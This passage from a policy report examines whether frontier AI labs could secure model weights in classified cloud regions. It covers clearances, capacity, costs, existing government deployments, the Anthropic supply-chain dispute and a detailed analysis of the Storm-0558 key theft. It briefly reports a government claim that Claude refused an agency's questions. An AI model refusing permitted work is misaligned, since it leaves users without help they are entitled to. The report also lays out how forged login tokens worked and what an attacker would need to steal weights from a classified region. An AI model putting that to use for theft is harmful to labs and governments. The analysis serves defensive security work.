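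A lab could avoid much of this trouble by keeping an untouched commercial version outside the region and allowing only a copy in. That makes sense for serving the government, but a thief could still steal the commercial version from wherever the lab kept it.

The government could change the position more broadly, because the ownership condition follows Executive Order 13526, the presidential order on classified information, which a president can amend without a new law. There is also an exception under the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the Department of Energy classify privately generated information about nuclear weapons. The classification section does not settle whether this power would cover a model that had learned such information from public sources.

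Amazon's launch announcement covers only classified workloads, not what else a tenant may keep beside them. A small contract might justify bringing in one model, but it is unclear whether DCSA would accept it as a reason to store every model the lab owns, or how much commercial research the lab could do on the same machines. When the contract ends, the government can terminate the facility clearance, after which the lab must return or dispose of its classified material. Before moving commercial weights onto the system, the lab would need a written agreement on how it could retrieve them.

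### An invented lab of 3,000 people

An example with invented numbers shows how the staffing rules would affect a lab. The lab has 3,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are not US citizens. It wins a Defense Department contract to adapt its newest model to analyze Secret documents, and the work requires 150 people. The government has cleared 120 of them so far.

| Group (invented numbers) | People | Can they log in? |
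|---|---|---|
| Foreign citizens | 1,000 | No, apart from perhaps one or two with a limited authorization |
| US citizens with no role in the contract | 1,850 | No |
| US citizens on the contract, still waiting | 30 | Only if the government grants temporary clearances |
| US citizens on the contract, with clearances | 120 | Yes, for the files they need |

So 120 people, or 4% of the staff, could use the system. Most of the rest are US citizens, but the lab has no grounds to request clearances for them because they have no role in the contract.

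How much this matters depends on where the lab keeps its other copies. If it has one in a commercial data center, nearly everyone can keep working as before, but a thief can still target that copy. If the only copy is in the region, much of the lab's work stops.

Suppose 300 researchers and engineers work directly on this model, and a third of them are foreign citizens. Even if all 120 cleared employees came from this group, 180 people would lose access. They could no longer inspect the model's internal calculations, test its safety or investigate why a training run had failed. The lab would also have to staff its night and weekend shifts from the remaining 120. If it won enough government work to get clearances for all 200 citizens in the group, the 100 foreign employees would still have no access.

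Some foreign engineers could help from outside the region by writing and testing code on a smaller model in an ordinary office, and a cleared colleague could take the code in by an approved transfer. If it then failed on the full-sized model, the engineers could not look at the machine. The cleared colleague would have to describe the fault without revealing anything classified, or wait for permission to send out the error log, so a repair that normally takes an hour could take days.

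The public chatbot would stop completely without an internet connection, even if every employee had a clearance.

Restricting access has a security benefit, because a foreign intelligence service would have 120 employees to recruit from instead of 300, and the government would have investigated all 120. A lab that ran its own air gap could make the same reduction, but it could choose people by their jobs and admit foreign researchers it had vetted itself. The citizenship rules protect the government's secrets, so a facility containing only the lab's property would not need those rules.

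### How much capacity exists

A lab needs little capacity to archive a model's weights. They fit on a small stack of disks, and encryption can protect them without a classified cloud. The region would be more useful for running or training a model, which takes large numbers of accelerators.

On November 24, 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities*, 2025), Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion on computing for the US government. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, with construction due to begin in 2026. Operators measure a data center's size in electrical power because power limits how many chips it can run.

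The total covers GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions, and Amazon did not announce how much each would get. GovCloud is connected to the internet, so any capacity added there would not help a lab looking for an air gap.

Most of the plan had yet to be carried out by the summer of 2026. At the June summit, Levy called 1.3 gigawatts "the goal," according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*. MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data* reported his remarks in the same terms. Neither article mentions a finished building or a number of megawatts in service.

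Amazon will also have to divide the capacity among the three grades. As an illustration, an equal split would give the Secret grade about 433 megawatts, which Amazon might divide again between its two Secret regions, which are far apart. A lab could not make up the difference by borrowing machines from another grade, because the accelerators in a large training run exchange results constantly, and Amazon keeps its classified regions separate from GovCloud to prevent that kind of traffic.

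A lab would also have to compete with government agencies for capacity. Amazon announced the expansion for existing and future government customers, and says it serves more than 11,000 government agencies. Most will never need a classified region, but the military and intelligence agencies do, and they are likely to get capacity first. Amazon has not announced how much of the new capacity it will set aside for companies using ASCI.

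The type of chip could also be a problem. Amazon plans to install Nvidia hardware and its own Trainium chips. A lab that had built its software around Google's TPU chips would have to adapt it before it could train in the region.

Smaller jobs look more realistic. Running one model for a few hundred cleared users takes a tiny fraction of the power needed to train it. A lab might also get enough machines for specialized training or for safety research on a finished model. Moving a whole frontier training program into the Secret regions might require Amazon to build a dedicated site, and the lab would have to persuade the government to allow it.

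### What it would cost

Amazon charges ASCI customers for what they use, so a lab would not have to pay for a building up front. But neither the launch announcement nor AWS's page on the Secret cloud includes a price list. The Defense Department can buy Secret Region services through a General Services Administration schedule, a government purchasing contract with terms agreed in advance. A private company using ASCI may not get the same terms.

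Prices are probably higher than in a commercial region because cleared engineers are harder to hire and AWS has to buy separate equipment for tenants from outside the government. AWS also can't rent idle machines in a classified region to the general public, so cleared customers may have to cover more of the cost of those machines. Only a quotation would show how large the price difference is.

Amazon's expansion plan, at $50 billion for 1.3 gigawatts, works out to about $38 million per megawatt, or about $3.8 billion for a 100-megawatt facility. This is a rough estimate, because $50 billion is a maximum, the plan includes unclassified regions, and Amazon has not itemized what the money covers. A lab that had never built such a facility would also lack Amazon's experience and bargaining power with suppliers.

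Much of such a budget would probably go to accelerators, which the lab needs wherever it works. Renting could save that money only if the lab used the machines part of the time. A lab that trains models around the clock would save much less, and would rent mainly to save time.

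## Frontier models already running on classified systems

A lab can get its weights into a classified region without qualifying as a tenant. Government agencies have run commercial AI models on classified networks since 2024, mainly through companies that already had the necessary approvals, such as Palantir, Amazon and Microsoft. The lab supplies the model, and one of these companies runs the machines.

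### Claude on Palantir's and Amazon's systems

In November 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a partnership with AWS and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military and intelligence agencies. According to the press release, which TechPowerUp (2024) published, Claude ran in a Palantir environment accredited at IL6. AWS supported that environment and provided SageMaker, its service for running AI models. In June 2025, Anthropic added Claude Gov, a set of custom models for government customers. The Washington Times (2025) reported that only people who worked in classified environments could use them.

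The military used Claude mostly to summarize and search information. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it was more like a chatbot than an agent free to act. It ran on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons.

Anthropic's staff apparently cannot access the model weights after delivery. LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026) reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, told a court that employees could not log in to military systems, change the model or switch it off. An update would need approval from both the government and the cloud provider, which the court papers indicate is AWS. In a later filing, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company argued that it had no visibility into the model once deployed, and that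 the Pentagon could test each model before deployment.

Anthropic made these statements in a lawsuit, and they supported its case. But *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government later dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The two sides therefore no longer seem to disagree on this point.

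An attacker who takes over an Anthropic employee's account cannot use it to log in to the classified copy of the weights. But if an administrator at AWS or Palantir copied the weights, Anthropic would have no logs of its own to check and would have to rely on those companies or the government to notice. It is not public which of their administrators could read the machines' memory.

### OpenAI's models on Microsoft's classified cloud

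Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its classified regions. Phillips (2025) announced in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* that the service had approval for Microsoft's Top Secret cloud under ICD 503, the intelligence directive on accepting risk. DISA approved the service at IL6 in February 2025. FedScoop reported that the models in the Top Secret cloud included GPT-4o, which OpenAI was also offering to the public through ChatGPT.

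Microsoft sells the models as a finished service, so it keeps the weights on its own machines and agencies send questions to the models there. Officials authorize the service as a whole. In its announcement, Microsoft doesn't explain who must approve replacing a model with a newer version.

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026 and published parts of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). (The Trump administration uses "Department of War" as a second name for the Defense Department.) The models may run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices," meaning computers in the field. OpenAI presents this as a safeguard against autonomous weapons, but it also helps protect the weights, because an enemy could capture such a device and take it apart.

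OpenAI also kept more control than Anthropic says it had. OpenAI itself runs and updates the safety software around the model, including classifiers (programs that check for forbidden uses). Cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside the government's staff. This gives the lab a better chance of noticing misuse. But each update needs a route into the classified network, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit any engineer with access.

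OpenAI didn't name the cloud provider in its account. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted, citing the New York Times, that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud the government uses.

### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. The agreements cover IL6 and "Impact Level 7," a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

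The announcement did not mean that the models were already deployed. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already under contract, while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon gave no dates for when the models would be available.

It also left out who would operate the machines. The list includes companies that develop models and companies that rent out computers, and several do both. A Google model could run on Google's own equipment or in another provider's region, and that choice would determine whose administrators could access its weights.

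Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon for the full terms of all eight agreements. Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had provided no details beyond permission for "lawful operational use" on classified systems. Her ten questions cover surveillance, weapons, testing and how the Pentagon chose the companies, but not how it will protect their model weights.

Theft of the weights may not matter for some of the models, because anyone can download weights that a developer has published. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said the department wanted open-source models as well as proprietary ones.

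### An OpenAI model on a government supercomputer

In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, announced that o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, was running on its government-owned Venado supercomputer (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The laboratory had used Venado for open science before moving it to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories share it.

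Los Alamos did not say in its announcement how o3's weights reached the machine. Because the machine had no internet connection, someone would have had to carry them in on a disk or send them through an approved transfer system. A courier with an encrypted disk gives an attacker fewer chances than a permanent connection does, because the trip happens once and guards can supervise it. But the disk would hold another copy of the weights, and someone would have to make sure that copy was destroyed.

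Private companies remain involved despite government ownership. Triad National Security, a contractor, manages Los Alamos for the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reports that Microsoft was to help deploy the model under the plan OpenAI announced in January 2025. It is not public whether OpenAI or Microsoft staff kept any access after deployment.

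Still, a government supercomputer, like a lab's own facility, can run without much of a cloud provider's control plane. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* cautions that closed nuclear networks are not immune to cyberattack, and that the unclassified research systems around them are more exposed. An AI company working with a national laboratory might therefore lose data from these research systems even if nobody breached the classified network.

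The information available on each deployment is uneven:

| Deployment | Who operates the machines | Who can reach the weights | Who approves updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, from 2024 | AWS, with Palantir running the software platform | Probably some cleared AWS or Palantir staff; Anthropic says its own employees cannot log in | The government and the cloud provider, according to Anthropic |
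| OpenAI's models in Microsoft's classified regions | Microsoft | Probably some cleared Microsoft staff | Officials authorize the service; the process for each new model is not public |
| OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 | A cloud provider that OpenAI did not name | Not public; cleared OpenAI engineers assist the government | OpenAI for its safety software; not public for the model |
| The eight agreements of May 2026 | Mostly not public | Not public | Not public |
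| o3 on Venado | Los Alamos | Probably some laboratory administrators | Not public |

### The copies that stay outside

All of these arrangements exist to protect the government's documents. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation. When an analyst asks a question, the system searches a library of files the analyst is cleared to read and gives the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Many systems then delete the exchange. The model's weights don't change, so they don't store any secrets, and the lab can keep selling the same model elsewhere.

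The isolation also protects the weights inside the region, but not copies elsewhere. While Microsoft was running GPT-4o for Top Secret work, OpenAI was serving it to the public from ordinary data centers. Microsoft also offers OpenAI models, including the GPT-5.1 series, in its government cloud for unclassified work. Claude Gov is a custom version, but it probably has much in common with the Claude models that Anthropic sells commercially, so a thief who wanted Claude's abilities could steal one of those instead.

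A hypothetical example shows how much the other copies matter. Suppose a lab has three copies of a model in commercial data centers, each with an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that all three stay safe is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 85.7%, so the chance that at least one is stolen is about 14.3%. Now suppose a copy in a classified region has a yearly risk of only 0.5%.

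| Where the copies are | Calculation | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three commercial | 1 − 0.95³ | 14.3% |
| Three commercial, one classified | 1 − (0.95³ × 0.995) | 14.7% |
| One commercial, one classified | 1 − (0.95 × 0.995) | 5.5% |
| One classified | 1 − 0.995 | 0.5% |

Adding the classified copy slightly raises the lab's overall risk, even though that copy is ten times safer than any of the others. Deleting two of the commercial copies cuts the risk by more than half, and the lab could do that without a classified region.

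The risks are unlikely to be independent. If all three commercial copies were behind the same login system, one stolen key might give access to all of them. In the extreme case, where a thief gets either all three or none, the commercial risk falls to 5%. Adding the classified copy would still raise the total risk by up to half a percentage point.

Few labs could choose the option in the last row of the table, because a model that exists only in a classified region cannot serve the public. That option would make more sense for a model the lab has not released yet. But the lab would also have to train the model in the region, because training it elsewhere would leave copies there.

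### The plan for training on secret data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to set up classified environments where AI companies could train models on secret data. According to a summary of the report in Developments Today, Anthropic was among the possible participants. Defense officials argued that custom models would better understand military terms and methods of analysis.

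Training a model on a document is riskier than letting it read the document. Details of the text may end up in the weights, where they are very hard to find or remove, and a user could later extract them with the right question. Intelligence agencies normally restrict each secret to the people who need it. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if everyone's assistant is trained on everything. An analyst who works on Iraq, for example, might be able to ask for the names of informants in Asia. Raymond now runs a company that prepares files for retrieval systems, so he has a commercial interest in agencies choosing retrieval over training, but his objection doesn't depend on whose product they buy.

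It is unclear how far the plan has progressed. The Pentagon's announcement in May covered the use of AI on classified networks but did not mention training, and it is not publicly known whether any of the environments has opened.

Even if they open, they probably won't be suitable for a lab's main training. The reported plan is for custom versions of models, so a company would start with weights it had already trained elsewhere, and that earlier version would still be in a commercial data center. Further training also generally takes far less computing power than training a frontier model from scratch, so the Pentagon could meet its own needs with much smaller facilities than a lab would want.

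The results would also be hard to take out, because the government could treat the new weights as classified. Developments Today points out that the lab's cleared employees might not even be able to discuss the work with colleagues, although researchers normally use what they learn from one training run to plan the next.

A lab could avoid the problem of secret data by training only on its own commercial data inside the environment. The government would have to agree that protecting the lab's research served a government purpose, and then provide enough accelerators. It might agree if it came to see frontier models as national assets, but the reported plan doesn't treat them that way.

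### Why the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk

A lab can keep its weights in a classified region only as long as the government is willing to have them there. In early 2026, the government became unwilling to have Anthropic's weights there, in a dispute about how the military could use Claude.

In July 2025, Anthropic was one of four AI companies that received Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the company asked for two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered current models too unreliable to control weapons without human involvement, and it regarded mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights.

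After the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies on February 27 to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He issued the formal designations in March under two laws.

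The Pentagon argues that it cannot rely on a supplier that restricts what the military does. Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battle-management software, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argued that many of the Pentagon's suppliers could not use Claude for their work because they develop weapons. He described much broader restrictions than the two exceptions Anthropic says it asked for.

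In court, the government relied on more specific incidents. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two from the government's evidence: Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic held that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. Anthropic said publicly that it had never objected to particular military operations. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic had also resolved the problem of Claude's refusals.

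### How the courts ruled

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately, with conflicting results. In August 2026, a federal judge in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which lets agencies exclude risky suppliers. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under this law without bad intent, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

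The government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the appeals court still found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. By that reasoning, any lab that puts weights behind a government air gap can count as a threat to them because it makes the next version, even if it cannot access the weights inside the region.

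Every lab that develops its own models fits this description. OpenAI arguably fits it better than Anthropic did, because it publicly claims the right to run and update its safety software in classified deployments. The Pentagon accepted that arrangement, which suggests a lab's technical access matters less than whether the government trusts it to cooperate.

According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials told the court that Hegseth had decided first and supplied his reasons afterwards. They also warned that labs would stop building safeguards if any restriction the Pentagon disliked could lead to this label.

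### What the label did to Claude's access

Hegseth's order excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's classified systems, but the military continued to use Claude for some time. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC. Breaking Defense reported in May that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

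Removing a model is technically easy. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." Getting the replacement approved takes much longer, as does rebuilding the tools and habits that depend on the old model. Public accounts don't explain who deletes the old weights or whether the lab can check that no copy remains.

The designation upheld in September was still in force on November 20, 2026, when Michael said Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he ruled out "war activities" and supply-chain work, which leaves room for other uses. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The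 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The label would also make it harder for Anthropic to rent classified capacity of its own, since a company normally needs government work to get access. Other agencies could still hire Anthropic, so it might find a sponsor outside the Pentagon. But the Pentagon oversees clearances for most contractors.

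The government would have had power over Anthropic even if the company had stayed out of classified regions. Hegseth originally announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have barred AWS, a military contractor, from renting Anthropic even ordinary commercial machines. The California judge permanently blocked that order. In June, as Harris and Cho recount, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to keep two of its newest models away from all foreign nationals. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer until the government lifted the restriction on June 30.

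The two arrangements differ in who physically holds the weights during such a dispute. A lab with its own building might have to stop selling a model, but its employees could still log in and work on it. If the only copy were in a classified region, the government and the cloud provider would control it, and the lab would have to ask them to return it. A careful lab would therefore keep a backup elsewhere, despite the added risk of theft.

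## Storm-0558: the theft of a Microsoft signing key

A tenant in any cloud region depends on the provider's login system, which the tenant cannot inspect or repair. In the best-known failure of such a system, in May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

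The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of federal officials and private security experts. The secretary of homeland security announced its review in August 2023, and the Board interviewed 20 organizations, including Microsoft, which cooperated fully.

The hackers broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, which customers reach over the internet, and not into a classified region. But Microsoft runs classified regions too, and a lab that rents a region from any provider has to trust that provider's signing keys, just as Exchange Online customers have to trust Microsoft's.

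### How a signed login token works

When someone logs in to a cloud service, a login server checks their password and any second proof of identity, such as a code or a hardware key. Repeating this check for every click would be slow, so the server issues a token, a short digital document that the user's browser can show to other services. The process has five steps:

1. The user proves their identity to the login server.
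2. The server writes a token that names the user, the service they want and the time when the token expires.
3. The server signs the token with a private signing key. The signature comes from a calculation on the token's contents, so any later change to the contents makes it invalid.
4. The user's browser presents the token to the mail service.
5. The mail service checks the signature with a matching public key, which doesn't have to be secret. If the signature is valid, the service opens the mailbox.

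In this design, the mail service doesn't need to confirm with the login server that it issued the token. Sophos' *Microsoft hit by Storm season* explains that this lets servers on different networks check tokens without sharing a constantly changing list of genuine ones. But anyone with a copy of the private key can create a token in any user's name without going through the login server, so a strong password doesn't protect the victim.

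A valid signature proves only that someone used a particular key. The mail service must also check that the key is authorized for that user. Microsoft has one login system for consumers, called Microsoft Account (MSA), and another for companies and agencies, now called Entra ID. In its first disclosure of the intrusion, Microsoft (2023) explained that the two systems issue keys separately and that each key should work only in the system that issued it.

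### An old key and a missing check

The stolen key was a consumer key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Providers normally replace, or rotate, their signing keys from time to time so that a stolen key soon becomes useless. Microsoft had automated rotation for its enterprise system and meant to do the same for its consumer system, where employees still rotated keys by hand, and only rarely. According to the Board, Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys altogether in 2021, after a manual rotation contributed to a major cloud outage. It had planned to retire the 2016 key that March but delayed doing so. No automatic alert warned the responsible teams that an old key was still active, so services still accepted it in 2023.

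The key should have given access only to consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes how it also gave access to government mailboxes. In 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys for consumer and enterprise accounts in a shared list, because customers wanted applications that worked with both. Its software libraries checked whether a signature was valid but not whether the key belonged to the right system, so developers had to add the second check themselves. When Microsoft switched its mail service to the shared list in 2022, its developers wrongly assumed that the library performed both checks.

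The key and the flaw together gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. The Board concluded that without the flaw, the intrusion would not have affected the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other enterprise customer.

A stolen key may also become more valuable while a thief holds it. Microsoft suspects that Storm-0558 obtained the key during an earlier break-in, in 2021. If so, the key gave access only to consumer mail when the group stole it, and changes Microsoft made to other software a year later extended that access to government mail.

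| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Microsoft creates the consumer signing key |
| March 2021 | Microsoft misses its planned date for retiring the key |
| April to August 2021 | Storm-0558 has access to Microsoft's corporate network |
| 2022 | Microsoft's mail service starts using the shared list of keys |
| May 15, 2023 | First known access to victims' mailboxes |
| June 16, 2023 | The State Department reports suspicious activity to Microsoft |
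| June 24, 2023 | Microsoft invalidates the key |
| July 11, 2023 | Microsoft discloses the intrusion |
| September 6, 2023 | Microsoft publishes an explanation of the theft |
| March 12, 2024 | Microsoft corrects the explanation |

The intrusion may have started before May 15, because the standard retention period for the relevant logs was only 30 days. The Board says that the key was invalidated on June 24 and that Microsoft discovered the forged tokens on June 26, but it does not explain why the key was invalidated first.

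### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security team, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, with the help of an alarm the team had built and named "Big Yellow Taxi." The alarm used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records each time a program opens messages in a mailbox. The team had worked out which programs normally did this and how often, so that the alarm would go off when the pattern changed.

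The department had this log only because it paid for Microsoft's more expensive G5 license, which few if any of the other victims had. The license alone would not have been enough, since the Board heard that few organizations analyzed this very large log in detail. The department had three years of experience with unusual mailbox access. Its alarm had produced false positives before, and the June activity could have been normal, but the team investigated it anyway.

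By June 19, the team had found six compromised accounts, some belonging to staff who were preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. In addition to the 22 organizations, Microsoft identified 503 affected personal accounts worldwide, at least 391 of them in the United States.

Storm-0558 could have taken much more. Microsoft thinks the group kept to a few valuable targets to reduce the risk of discovery. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Shir Tamari of the security company Wiz said the key might also have opened SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams, along with customers' own applications that accepted Microsoft accounts. Microsoft maintains that the hackers used the key only for email.

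For a lab, the attacker's identity matters as much as the method. Investigators have linked Storm-0558 to the group behind the 2009 break-in at Google and the 2011 theft of secret codes from the security company RSA. According to Google, the 2009 group tried to learn where companies kept the source code of their login systems, which engineers worked on it and how the companies managed their keys. RAND's upper security levels describe this kind of patient, state-backed attacker, and the group evidently considered cloud login systems worth more than a decade of effort.

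### What customers could not do

The State Department's security team did about as well as any customer could, but it had no way to end the intrusion because only Microsoft could invalidate the key or repair the check in its mail service. According to the Board's report, the hackers entered six more State accounts between June 21 and June 24, after the department had reported the problem. BTW Media reports that the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described mitigation as Microsoft's responsibility in an advisory at the time.

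Most of the usual advice to victims was useless. Congressman Don Bacon received an email from Microsoft telling him to change his password. He thought the email looked fraudulent, so he changed the password directly instead of following the link, but the hackers had never needed his password. The FBI later told him that he had done nothing wrong.

Based on Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre first suspected that the hackers were stealing genuine tokens from victims' devices, particularly iPhones and iPads. It spent two days collecting devices before this theory proved wrong. CISA tried to reproduce the attack but could not forge a token without the stolen key, so it could test only the later steps.

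The Commerce Department's experience is closest to what a typical tenant could expect. Microsoft notified the department on June 23 and first reported that the hackers had taken data on June 21. Logs later showed access from June 6. Microsoft turned on more detailed logging after the intrusion, but it could not provide the full earlier record because it had never collected one for customers without the expensive license. The department also asked for logs that Microsoft's internal teams used, but received only part of them.

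A lab storing model weights would need a log like MailItemsAccessed from the start of its contract, recording every program and person that opened the files, including the provider's own staff. The Board recommended that all cloud providers supply such logs without extra charge and keep them for at least six months by default. For systems that hold signing keys, it recommended keeping logs for as long as a key is active and at least two years after it expires.

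### The explanation Microsoft withdrew

It is still not known how the key left Microsoft. In September 2023, Microsoft published an apparent explanation involving a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that the computer saves when the program fails so that engineers can look for the cause.

According to this account, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021. The software that makes crash dumps should have removed the key, but a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of two operations, left it in. Microsoft's scanners did not detect the key. Employees then moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging system on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that system. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft, but called this the most probable explanation.

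According to the Board, Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a telecommunications software company, in 2020, and believes that Storm-0558 had compromised an engineer's device there before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate login, which the hackers used to enter its network. They looked for documents about identity systems, but nothing directly connects that break-in to the stolen key.

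The crash dump may never have existed in the form Microsoft described. Soon after publishing its account, Microsoft realized that it had found no dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November 2023 but did not correct the public account until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft then explained that the race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the isolated network, not whether it could contain the key. Moving dumps out of that network had not been standard practice, although no rule prohibited it at the time.

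Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material." The Board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found and fixed the cause could not judge their own risk correctly. Outside researchers had doubts even before the correction. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* praised Microsoft for publishing so much but complained that the account raised as many questions as it answered.

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider who copied the key when it was new and an adversary with a quantum computer. It found no evidence of an insider and considers one unlikely. Its leading theory is still that staff mistakes caused the key to leave the signing system, and that the hackers obtained it through the engineer's account. When the Board finished its report, Microsoft could not show how or when the key was stolen, or rule out that the group had taken other keys.

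The crash-dump theory is unproven, but it describes a realistic way for secrets to leave an isolated system. When engineers investigate a failure, the most useful evidence is often a copy of the machine's memory. If the machine runs an AI model, that copy could include decrypted weights. A lab in a classified region would have to find out what the provider's maintenance staff may copy after a crash, where they may take it and who checks it first.

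### What the Board blamed

The Board held Microsoft responsible for the intrusion and called the company's security culture "inadequate." It cited the decision to stop rotating keys as an example of how Microsoft weighed risks, and thought the company should then have prioritized automatic rotation. Customers had complained about the 2021 outage, while an aging key caused no trouble until someone used it. The Board recommended that Microsoft's managers consider postponing new features until security had substantially improved.

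A separate intrusion strengthened the Board's view. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that hackers had entered the email accounts of its staff, and it later said they had also reached some of its source code and internal systems. The US government has linked the hackers to Russian foreign intelligence.

Other large providers had changed their login systems after the 2009 attacks, in ways that would have made this theft less useful:

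- Google relies as far as possible on stateful tokens. It records each token in a database when it issues it and later checks the token against the record, so a forged token fails even if its signature is valid.
- AWS gives each customer's users their own keys. Instead of presenting a general token, the user's software signs each request in a way that authorizes only that action.
- Oracle requires each customer to have its own pair of keys, so a thief who steals one does not gain access to everybody else.

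These descriptions came from the companies themselves, which compete with Microsoft, and the Board wanted CISA to check providers' practices every year and publish the results. AWS's design is relevant because AWS runs the Secret Region that private companies can now rent. The 2023 method, which used one stolen key to sign tokens for everyone, would be hard to repeat against a system like that. AWS must still protect the central secrets its login system depends on, and a thief who obtained them could presumably do great damage too.

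The Board also found that compliance rules for federal systems did not consistently require good practice in managing keys or issuing tokens. It recommended revising the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalog of security controls, which is one of the two sets of rules that AWS lists for its Top Secret cloud. A provider could therefore be validly accredited under the unrevised catalog while using signing keys as old as Microsoft's.

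### Would the attack work in a classified region?

Neither the Board's report nor Microsoft's account of the key theft discusses Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret regions. Neither indicates that the hackers reached a classified system, but they also don't state whether those regions ran software with the same flaw or which keys they accepted.

Some of Microsoft's government products share a login system with its commercial ones. The basic government edition of Office 365, called GCC, uses the same Entra ID service as commercial customers. Two stricter editions, GCC High and DoD, use a separate Entra ID in Azure Government. Microsoft describes its Secret and Top Secret clouds as air-gapped, which implies that they have their own login servers. The Board noted that State had a license designed for government agencies but did not specify which login system came with it.

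To steal model weights from a classified region with a forged token, an attacker would need all of the following:

1. A signing key that the region's services trust, or a flaw that makes them accept another one.
2. A computer on a network that leads to the region.
3. An account name with permission to read the weights.
4. A way to get terabytes of data out.

In 2023, the internet provided the second and fourth. Even with the right key, hackers in another country could not have sent a token to a region with no internet connection unless they first got onto one of the classified networks connected to it.

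The amount of data also matters. If the average email took up 100 kilobytes (an assumed figure), the 60,000 taken from the State Department would total about 6 gigabytes. A terabyte of weights is more than 160 times as large and is harder to move unnoticed, especially through a cross-domain system.

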